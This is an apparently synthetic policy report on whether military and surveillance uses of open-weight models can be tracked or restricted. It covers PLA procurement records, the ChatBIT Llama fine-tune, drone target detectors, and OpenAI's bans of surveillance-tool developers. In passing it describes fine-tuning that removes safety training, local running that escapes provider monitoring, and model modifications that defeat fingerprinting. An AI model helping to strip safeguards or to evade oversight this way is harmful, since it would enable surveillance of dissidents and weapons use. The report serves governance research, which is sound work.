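# Tracking and Restricting Military and Surveillance Uses of Open-Weight AI Models

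## What open weights are and what controlling their end use would require

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run, copy or change the model. Armies, intelligence services and police forces can do this as easily as anyone else. Governments and developers have tried or proposed licence clauses, export controls, identity checks and other measures to keep such models out of weapons and surveillance systems, or at least to find out when they are used there. All of these measures face the same difficulty, because the developer hands over the whole working model on the day of release.

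### Weights, hosting and derivatives

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a spectrum of openness, from models a company keeps to itself, through chatbots and programming interfaces (APIs), to downloadable weights, and finally to releases that also include the training data and code. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders cannot rebuild such a model from scratch without the data and code, but they can alter it extensively. For controlling end use, the distinction that matters is between API access and downloadable weights.

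Hosted models run on the supplier's servers and answer requests that customers send through an API. The supplier can monitor usage, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capabilities, lists roughly these powers and adds that the supplier loses all of them over a copy once it is downloaded.

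Armed forces use hosted models too. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for a Pentagon platform with 3 million civilian and military users. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that it launched in August for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. OpenAI knows who this customer is. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, acknowledges that providers have only a narrow view of what customers do with a model.

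Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models locally on consumer hardware. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, observes that this also removes the models from the monitoring a cloud provider could do. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, timed OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on several machines. It produced 23 tokens (word fragments) a second on a MacBook Air and 262 on a desktop with a high-end graphics card, compared with 155 for the hosted GPT-5. The largest open models still need substantial computing power and expertise.

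Holders of the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to suit a task. The same technique can remove safety training. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten hostile training examples compromised a model's safeguards at a cost of under $0.20. That price was for OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, so closed models can have this weakness too, but OpenAI can close the account of a customer who exploits it.

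A derivative is a model made by altering another model's weights. People make derivatives by fine-tuning models, merging them, or quantizing them (storing the weights less precisely so that they fit on smaller machines). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. One IBM model, granite-3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations.

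In distillation, by contrast, a developer trains one model on another's outputs without using its weights, so even a hosted model can be distilled. The new model need not contain any of the original's weights. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) nevertheless count distilled models as possible derivative works in the legal sense. They find this category much broader for AI models than for ordinary software.

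### From release to end use

The path from developer to soldier is easiest to see where the companies involved have described it, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released the model on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits use for any purpose, together with a separate usage policy, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Until then, OpenAI could see everything that was happening with the model, and could have changed it, changed the terms or withheld the weights.

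After a model is published, the repository that hosts it is better placed to track it, since it can count downloads, and it can also take the model down. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accordingly suggests that governments look to the companies that host models, for download or for running, when they want to track the use of open ones. But a repository's logs record only file transfers. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had Hugging Face's internal logs, covering 2.2 billion downloads. They had to clean the logs heavily before using them to measure popularity, because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. One popular program for running models, for example, downloads a small, outdated Meta model as part of its routine testing.

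Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy them to another site, a peer-to-peer network or a hard drive. The original repository has no record of downloads from that copy. Only whoever runs the mirror can see who downloads the model from it or refuse them. Removing the original still deters many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a determined user can find the copy.

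Adaptation comes next. Much of it happens in public, but if someone adapts a model in private, nobody else sees this step. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, LM Studio's community account had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. A user may therefore never deal with the original developer.

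In this case the adapter was EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds AI for the US military. FitzGerald and colleagues at the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites. EdgeRunner is also the integrator, the firm that turns a model into a product and sells it. Unlike almost everyone earlier in the chain, an integrator usually knows both the model and the customer, and it can decline the sale. The public knows which model EdgeRunner 20B is based on because the company published a paper about it, but another firm could have taken the same steps without disclosing the base model.

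The path ends with the user. *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes EdgeRunner-Camo, a later model that EdgeRunner AI built with the US Army's AI integration centre. The model runs on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. Because no requests leave these computers, almost nobody can see what the model does except the army and any inspector, court or legislature with the power to ask.

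Users leave more records when they run a model on someone else's machines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between running a model locally, on a general cloud service, and on a platform that specialises in hosting models. By default, the developer can't see how the model is used in any of these cases, but the specialised platform knows which models its customers run and could work with the developer to monitor their use.

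### Restricting the model, the user or the use

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish limits on who may have a model from limits on what its users may do with it. A third kind of limit applies to the model itself, whoever has it. The developer can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or withhold the weights.

A developer that wants to keep a translation model out of signals intelligence could restrict the model, the user or the use. Restricting the model might mean removing a language, which refugees and tourists would then lose too. Restricting the user would mean barring the intelligence agency, even from translating routine documents. Restricting the use would mean barring anyone from translating intercepted messages. This last option comes closest to the developer's actual concern, but it is the only one that requires someone to know what text went into the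 model.

Access limits and refusals also have problems. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in early 2023 with limits on who could have it, to show how hard such limits are to enforce. Integrators may regard refusals as a defect. FitzGerald and colleagues plan to measure how often their models refuse requests, since a request that looks harmful from a consumer may be routine from a soldier.

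### What counts as military or surveillance use

Restrictions on use must name the uses they forbid, and "military" and "surveillance" are poor terms for doing so. The table ranks five cases by how directly the model's output can lead to someone being harmed.

| Case | What stands between output and harm | Would "no military use" cover it? | Would "no surveillance" cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army payroll | Almost everything; a mistake means late pay | Yes | No |
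| Search of lawful police evidence | An investigator, a prosecutor and a court | No | Arguably |
| Translation of intercepted messages | An analyst, perhaps a commander | Yes, if an army does it | Yes |
| Monitoring of dissidents | An officer who can detain the person named | Not if the police do it | Yes |
| Drone target recognition | A human operator, or nobody | Yes | Arguably |

A ban on military use would cover a military payroll clerk but not the secret police, and a ban on surveillance may cover a detective searching a seized phone under a warrant. Ranking the cases by legitimacy would also be reasonable. It would put the monitoring of dissidents at the bottom and move target recognition by a country defending itself against invasion much higher.

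Different uses also don't require separate products. FitzGerald and colleagues mention battlefield medicine, vehicle maintenance, combat arms and searching social media feeds for notable intelligence as uses for the same kind of small military model. Different uses often rely on the same ability, too, so software that can find the relevant message among a suspect's 40,000 can also find the critical one among a journalist's.

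A drafter can write a narrower ban, for example on "unlawful surveillance", which would still allow a detective's lawful searches. But whoever enforces it has to know the purpose and legal basis of a search, and which country's law applies, since a government that monitors dissidents may well have passed a statute allowing it. A broad ban is easier to apply because an outsider has to find out less about what happened inside the user's system, but it also forbids a lot of harmless work.

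### Five conditions for a restriction to work

Suppose a model's licence forbids the surveillance of political opponents, and a police force abroad uses the model for that purpose. The clause makes a difference to the people under surveillance only if five conditions are met.

A restriction on an open-weight model will stop a police force from using AI to read people's posts only if five conditions hold. The restriction must bind the force, either because the force accepted the licence or because a law applies to it (*reach*). Someone outside the force must be able to notice the breach (*detection*), and the developer must be able to tie the AI system to this model and this user (*attribution*). The breach must then lead to a penalty, such as a lawsuit, a fine, a prosecution or the loss of a supplier (*sanction*). Finally, the force must be unable to switch to an equally good model (*lack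 of substitutes*). If it can switch, the restriction keeps the developer from being associated with the surveillance but does not stop it.

The supplier of a hosted model can meet the first four conditions to a fair degree simply by running the service. Customers accept terms when they open an account, and the supplier can log their use, trace it to the account and close the account. The supplier has no control over substitutes. How fully each of the five conditions is met also depends on who the user is. For example, a defence contractor in the developer's own country is within reach of that country's courts in a way that a foreign intelligence service is not.

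### The argument that control is impossible

Many writers on open weights hold some part of the view that nobody can control what happens to a model after its weights are released. Together, the parts form an argument with one premise for each condition.

1. Reach: anyone can obtain the weights, including people who will ignore the licence and whom no relevant law binds. Kapoor and colleagues call use restrictions hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models (the ChatBIT case) against the terms of their licence. Export controls, for their part, generally leave published technology alone.
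2. Detection: the user runs the model on its own machines, and no signal comes back. Chae and colleagues write that developers often lack practical means to monitor or detect what happens downstream, even where a use policy might be legally enforceable.
3. Attribution: even when misuse comes to light, nobody can reliably trace it to a model and a user. Tse and colleagues list this among the things developers lose on release. Techniques for recognising a model exist, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some kinds of modification defeat them.
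4. Sanction: the developer cannot recall the weights or cut off a user who already has them. The same report finds it unclear who should answer for harm when someone modifies an open model for a harmful purpose.
5. Substitutes: a user who loses one model can take another. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, the larger sibling of gpt-oss-20b, on practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

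The conclusion is that no restriction on end use can work once the weights are public. If all five conditions are necessary, a restriction fails if even one premise is true, so a defender of the restriction has to show that all five are false in that case. The word "impossible" means that the claim covers every user and every use, with at least one premise true in each case.

People who accept much of this argument propose different responses. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes withholding the weights of the most capable systems. Tse and colleagues focus on the platforms that distribute models and the companies that deploy them, which they call the main remaining levers. Gomes expects restrictions on access to push users towards channels that are harder to observe, and would instead build checks into the chips that run the models.

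## How armed forces obtain and use open models

An armed force's work with an open model can leave evidence at several stages. Its researchers may publish a paper, which shows that a few people tried something, perhaps on a single machine. A unit may post a request for bids, which shows that it wanted a system and expected to pay for it. The buyer may then announce who won the contract, which shows that a company promised to supply the system. None of these three shows that anybody used the system in an operation. Occasionally, someone confirms that soldiers are using the finished system. News reports often don't distinguish between these stages, so a headline about China's army "using" DeepSeek may rest on evidence from any of them.

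### ChatBIT and other research with Llama

The most frequently discussed case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering and processing military intelligence. Six Chinese researchers built it on an early version of Meta's Llama and described it in a 2024 paper. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, reported for Reuters that the team included staff of two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The others came from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

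The team used an ordinary method, fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation think tank in Washington, cites the ChatBIT paper on the team's use of low-rank adaptation. In this technique, the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones that adjust the model's answers, which costs far less than retraining the whole model.

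Both accounts are inconsistent about which version of Llama ChatBIT used. They mention Llama 2 but date the model to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Llama 2 came out that July. Cheung's figure of one trillion training tokens also fits the first version. Meta released the two versions under different terms, so anyone who claims that ChatBIT breached a particular licence clause has to establish first which version it used.

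The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot from March 2023 that also builds on Llama. ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of how closely a text's wording matches a reference answer. When asked about the United States Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave a correct and detailed answer and Vicuna gave a wrong one. A model trained on military dialogue would be expected to answer military questions better than a year-old related model without that training, and the comparison doesn't show whether ChatBIT would help an intelligence analyst. The claim that ChatBIT beat models "90% as capable" as GPT-4 rests on a generous estimate of Vicuna's ability. The researchers didn't say whether ChatBIT had entered service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities.

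Meta called the use unauthorised, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice president there, dismissed the 100,000 records as "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens that go into most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because those trillions go into training the base model. Meta had already paid for that expensive step, and an army that starts from open weights gets the result for free. Fine-tuning takes far less data, and Vicuna's developers used only about 70,000 conversations.

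Researchers in China's arms industry have also used Llama. At the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, a team used Llama 2 to help a simulated aircraft jam enemy radar. Llama chose the general settings for the jamming, and a second kind of AI, trained by trial and error, made the split-second adjustments. Cheung reports that this raised the simulation's reward score by 25–31%. Researchers at an institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, used the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to work on the behaviour of computer-generated troops in war games. Both projects involved simulations, and a better score in a simulation need not mean better jamming. The papers therefore cannot support Cheung's conclusion that such adaptations are already improving China's defence capabilities.

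Chinese military researchers use open-weight models, but AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that some have also trained their own systems on the outputs of closed American models.

### Requests that name DeepSeek and Qwen

By 2025, attention had moved from Llama to Chinese models, and from research papers to procurement. PLA units advertise for suppliers on a public procurement portal, and some name the model they want. In those cases, nobody has to infer the model from the finished system.

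*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of documents over six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek. These were a tiny share of the several million notices the portal carried in that time, at about 25,000 a day. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, 2025), a Reuters story, drew on the news agency's own review of research papers, patents and procurement records. The version published in Taipei Times (2025) listed a dozen PLA tenders that indicated DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen, Alibaba's model family. The two counts are not fully independent, because Jamestown gave Cheung and Lau's report to Reuters before publication. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown found.

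The most specific examples come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its April 2026 paper by McFaul and Bresnick, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, quotes several requests. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system that would translate, extract key facts, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek in a command system for a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted it for propaganda and "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practise hacking and defence, that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

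One of McFaul and Bresnick's examples is a May 2025 request by a PLA laboratory for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US rules bar from export to China, for research that would use Qwen-32B and "DeepSeek-70B". They don't mention that the 70-billion-weight model DeepSeek had released that January is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own larger model. If the laboratory meant that model, as it probably did, it planned to use a model built on American weights, so even a request that names a model may not reveal the model's origin.

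Claims by sellers and developers are weaker evidence than requests. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. The Taipei Times version of the Reuters story describes it as powered by DeepSeek. DeepSeek's main models at the time, V3 and R1, accepted only text, so other software must have been handling the cameras and steering. DeepSeek may have been planning the route, interpreting orders or doing very little. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the speed means little without a measure of the assessments' quality.

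### Doubts among Chinese military experts

Cheung and Lau read Chinese military journals as well as tenders, and found plenty of enthusiasm for DeepSeek. Authors at the National University of Defense Technology praise it for needing less computing power, which lets it run on less advanced Chinese chips. Its Chinese origin also appeals to the PLA, which wants to depend less on foreign technology.

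Other military authors have doubts. Experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy consider R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles in the field. They prefer V3, which they describe as more compact, but complain that it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two are the same size, so the experts may have had a smaller version in mind. Evaluations at defence research institutes found that response times fluctuated, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that the tests had used too few samples for statistical confidence.

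Some analysts also fear that openness itself could let adversaries study the code, manipulate the model or extract data through it. Supporters of wide adoption respond by proposing safeguards, including tracing by watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a model or its output. So the PLA's own specialists want some of the same tools that outsiders want for tracking the models the PLA uses.

Given these doubts, the tenders seem more like part of a trial period, in which many units buy small systems to see what works, than signs of settled policy. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, reached a similar view using a much larger set of requests for AI of all kinds. Most of those requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system.

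### Who wins the contracts

Cheung and Lau report that private companies have won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools, and suggest that private firms react faster to new technology than state-owned ones. Their main example is Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a company from a coal-mining region in northern China that may work on classified projects. The defence contracts they describe, worth tens of millions of renminbi (a few million dollars), are all for AI hardware to run the model, which is itself free.

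*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study of contract awards, examined 338 suppliers that had each won at least two AI-related contracts from the PLA. Nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership. These firms won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned or were research institutions with defence ties. The contracts were small, averaging about $256,000 where the notice gave a price.

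The two findings can both be true. CSET counted everything from autonomous vehicles to data processing, and its records stop in December 2024, the month before R1 made DeepSeek famous. A language model that anyone can download suits a small private firm well, since the firm needs only a server, some engineers and a customer, and can do without a research laboratory or the developer's permission.

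Restricting integrators would make sense but would be difficult, because they are numerous Chinese companies selling to China's own army. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the private suppliers and research institutions in their data were not under US sanctions.

A developer may have no part in the military use of its open model. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions. Procurement notices don't show whether DeepSeek helped, because a notice that specifies DeepSeek looks the same whether the supplier just downloads the weights or works with DeepSeek's engineers.

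### The congressional investigation of 2026

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models. It dealt mostly with American businesses such as Airbnb and DoorDash but also drew on PLA purchasing records, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises.

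The earliest record is from October 2024, when a military buyer wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command information system that could support work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. A draft published for comment in May named the DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax model families and required them all to run on an internal network without internet access. A notice of 2 July called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, check their quality and assist clinical decisions.

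A notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same phrases from the Anhui notice of March 2025. The July notice may be a later stage of the same project, so it is not safe to count it as a second case.

The buyers in these notices want to run the models on their own isolated networks, where developers could not monitor them. They also treat the models as interchangeable, so a restriction adopted by only one of the two developers would have little effect on a buyer who will accept "DeepSeek or Qwen".

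The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August. From these visits they concluded, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a channel to each other, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. If the committees are right, the PLA gets help from a developer of open models as well as downloading them, and a developer that works with its country's army has no need to track what the army does with the weights.

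According to IANS, the report identifies no real operation that involved DeepSeek. The committees investigated for seven months and received classified briefings, but their report has a classified annex, so the public version may leave something out. Despite the papers and tenders, there is no public case of the PLA using an open language model in an operation.

The table sets out how much each collection of Chinese records covers and where it is weakest. None of them includes classified purchases.

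| Source | Records | Period | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and Lau | Dozens of procurement documents naming DeepSeek | Six months of 2025 | Reuters could not verify all the tenders; many systems are still pilots |
| Baptista and Potkin | Hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records | Mostly the two years to October 2025 | No proof that all the products exist |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 contract awards for AI of all kinds | January 2023 to December 2024 | Some notices from early 2023 are missing; no separate count of open models |
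| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests for AI of all kinds | January 2023 to December 2024 | No information on whether the PLA adopted anything; the requests are no longer online |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related procurement documents | About three years to April 2026 | Selected examples; no count of requests naming each model |
| IANS, on the House report | Five notices | October 2024 to July 2026 | A news summary, with no total for the records examined |

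### What drones run

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are probably too large to run on board a drone, although stories about DeepSeek and drone swarms suggest that they do. Each model has 671 billion weights and needs over 300 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to four bits per weight, which requires a rack of expensive chips. Cheung and Lau cite a Chinese paper's claim that DeepSeek can run on drones because it is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and a model one-eighth the size of a very large one can still be far too large for a drone.

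A drone needs an object detector to find a tank in a video image. The best-known family of detectors is YOLO ("you only look once"), whose weights have been free to download for about a decade. A YOLO model takes in one frame of video and marks each object it recognises with a box and a label. The smallest versions have about three million weights and run on a computer the size of a credit card. DeepSeek's V3 has roughly 200,000 times as many weights. A developer collects a few thousand pictures of the vehicles the drone should find, retrains the detector on them and loads it onto the drone. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, gave up computer vision research and explained in 2020 that he could no longer ignore the military applications and privacy concerns.

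The PLA's requests fit this pattern. Probasco and colleagues found that buyers who wanted help with targeting asked for computer vision, the fusion of data from several sensors, and in one case a neural-network classifier for recognising targets. The Reuters review found two dozen tenders and patents about drones that would recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. Where DeepSeek does appear, it is usually used for higher-level decisions. A Beihang University patent filing, for example, uses it to improve a drone swarm's decisions about small, slow, low-flying targets. In the radar-jamming experiment with Llama, a language model likewise chose the approach and a faster system carried it out.

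PLA experts want language models at the front. Cheung describes their interest in "lightweight" models for places with little computing power, and mentions one, Aiwu, whose developers say it works on crewed and uncrewed platforms. As small models improve, detectors and general models will become harder to tell apart, because some open models already take in images as well as text.

The detectors are harder to control. Their weights are public, and they have the most direct role in killing. They are also old and tiny, and a competent team could train a new one from scratch with public data. Limits on releasing the most capable models would not affect them, nor would rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power.

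### The United States, Ukraine and other users

American forces' use of open models is much easier to track because the companies involved advertise it. In November 2024, a few days after the ChatBIT story, Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Scale AI, one of those contractors, released Defense Llama, a version fine-tuned for tasks such as planning operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses. EdgeRunner AI likewise fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for military use.

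The Pentagon relies on hosted models for everyday work. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported in August that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil. Armed forces with good relations with the leading companies can use hosted models for office work and open weights where a connection would be dangerous or unavailable. The PLA can't count on service from American companies, so it has more reason to want weights that nobody can switch off.

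Company announcements are also imperfect evidence, because a firm that sells to the army wants to appear useful and is unlikely to publish trials that went badly. Scale AI and EdgeRunner AI have shown that their products exist and that the US military is a customer or partner. But how much soldiers rely on these products, and for what, is about as unclear as it is for DeepSeek in China.

In late 2025 Ukraine's digital ministry and the telecoms company Kyivstar publicly chose Google's Gemma, an open model, as the basis for a national language model. Military offices could well end up using the national model, but the choice of Gemma is not evidence that they do. Ukraine's best-known military AI systems are of other kinds, including drones that lock on to a target by themselves and Delta, a system that combines battlefield information for commanders.

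Probasco and colleagues list Delta, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and the American Maven as decision-support systems already in use. Their list isn't evidence that any of these systems uses an open model. Such a system may contain a downloaded model, one the army trained itself, a hosted service or a mixture, and its operators have little reason to say which. The same uncertainty applies to Russia, whose forces also fly drones with automatic targeting.

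Armed groups outside any state's control could obtain and use open models in much the same way. A small language model runs on a laptop and an object detector on even cheaper hardware, and neither requires an account. Such groups don't post tenders, so evidence would have to come from captured equipment, their own propaganda or investigators, who do sometimes find it. The foreword to the House report cites public accounts of attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on an open DeepSeek model. The attack came to light because the victims had computers that could be examined.

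### Why so much of the evidence is Chinese

Most of the documented cases above are Chinese, but that doesn't establish that the PLA uses open models more than anyone else. The PLA publishes, in surprising detail, what it wants to buy. Probasco and colleagues think it does so at least partly to attract companies outside the traditional arms industry, which would never hear of a secret tender.

This also skews the picture within China. Public notices are most useful for small, quick jobs that a commercial software firm could do, such as installing a downloadable language model on an office network. The secret part of the budget presumably funds a different mix of projects. Public records may therefore overstate the role of language models in the PLA's AI while missing its most serious uses of them.

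The imbalance also reflects who does the research. The United States posts many of its military solicitations online too, but the researchers who have read thousands of tenders mostly work in Washington, and they study China because American policymakers want to know about it. McFaul and Bresnick's article, written while Congress was considering bills on chip exports, argues for tighter limits. That doesn't make their examples wrong, but nobody has published a comparable search of American, Russian or Israeli purchases for the names of open models.

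Without the procurement portal, the evidence on China would consist of research papers, patents and vendors' claims. The evidence on the United States is roughly of this kind, though the evidence of finished products in military hands is, if anything, better there. The Chinese record could also shrink. CSET still has its collection, but the original requests behind its 2026 study are no longer online, and CSET has left out references to individual documents because they are sensitive. Other researchers therefore can't easily check the requests. If the PLA stopped naming models in its notices but kept using them, outsiders would lose their best view of its use of open weights.

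## How police and surveillance agencies use open models

Surveillance agencies usually collect more material than their staff can read, watch or translate. An open language model lets them automate some of that work on their own computers. Most of the public evidence again comes from China, but much of it isn't from tenders, as the army evidence was. The best-documented case became public because someone building a monitoring tool asked ChatGPT to fix its code.

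### What language models add to older tools

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists in a database. Face recognition and object detection don't need a language model, and both were in wide commercial use before the AI boom of the early 2020s, as *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes. In 2022 the Chinese authorities tracked down people who had joined protests against Covid lockdowns, including some who had covered their faces, and warned them at home.

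Police also linked records long before they had language models. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) describes a 2018 Tsinghua University handbook with screenshots of a police system in Hunan Province. Officers could follow a person's hotel check-ins in real time, trace train and plane journeys, map phone contacts and receive a warning when someone "high risk" arrived in their area.

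These older systems need data in separate fields. A hotel check-in record has fields for the name, date and place, but a complaint letter or a joke about the president is free text. Language models can extract names and addresses from such text and put them into the fields the systems need.

Language models also make it easier to sort posts. The operator can describe a category in a sentence, such as "calls to attend a demonstration", and change it the next day, whereas a keyword filter misses slang and irony, and an older classifier needs many labelled examples for every category. The work takes little computing power. A MacBook Air running gpt-oss-20b at the 23 tokens a second that EdgeRunner AI measured could write ten-token labels for nearly 200,000 posts a day, not counting the time to process the posts.

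Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can describe scenes in video in words that an officer can search later. A detector finds only the kinds of object its developer trained it to find. Language models can also translate intercepted messages and draft the final report. Both kinds of model make mistakes at these tasks, and a fluent summary comes without a match score that could make the officer suspicious.

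### The Peer Review case

In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote in Chinese, were active during business hours in mainland China and seemed to type their prompts by hand, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025). OpenAI chose the name because the users were promoting and reviewing surveillance tools.

Much of what they did was office work. They looked up American think tanks and foreign politicians, and had ChatGPT translate and analyse screenshots of English documents, some of which announced protests for Uyghur rights in Western cities. They also asked it to write short comments about Chinese dissident groups and US politics, occasionally in the voice of an English speaker called "Thompson".

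The users also wrote what looked like sales material for a product called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". They said the tool took in posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, and that it picked out conversations about Chinese politics and society, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that these findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in Western countries, including Germany, Britain and the United States.

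Another of the banned accounts was debugging code that appeared to run the tool. For analysis and writing, the code most often named the model "llama3.1:8b". Ollama, a program for running models locally, uses that label for the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Compressed, the model takes up about five gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop.

OpenAI therefore had good evidence that somebody was building the tool but very little about its use. It saw no sign of the tool running on OpenAI's models, and it could not see whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code. It also could not verify the sales descriptions, which a vendor has reason to exaggerate. The claim about embassies and intelligence agents, for example, would help sell the tool to police.

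OpenAI wrote that judging the impact would require information from others, including "operators of any open-source models". But if the tool ran through Ollama on its owner's computers, the owner was the operator, and no third party could supply the missing information.

The identification of Llama is fairly solid because it comes from the code, not from guesses based on the tool's output. But an Ollama user can often switch models by changing one name in the code. The account's user was also working on another program, apparently for analysing malware, that referred to Qwen and DeepSeek. Losing access to Llama would probably have delayed this developer by only an afternoon.

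### OpenAI's later reports

Later users also asked ChatGPT for plans and paperwork. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes a user who wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan six large platforms for what the user called extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for comparing transport bookings with police records, to give police early warning of travel by people they classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk.

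Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that in the cases OpenAI had found, people typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the plan. Those other models were not necessarily open. OpenAI could not tell what technology the Uyghur proposal was meant to use, so that case is not evidence for or against the use of open models.

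OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations". These were campaigns to harass and silence critics of the Communist Party in China and abroad, and according to one status report they employed 300 people in the user's province. The user referred to the use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing posts and internal paperwork. The teams apparently used mostly open-weight models that they ran themselves. Teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and the object detector YOLOv8, according to one monthly report.

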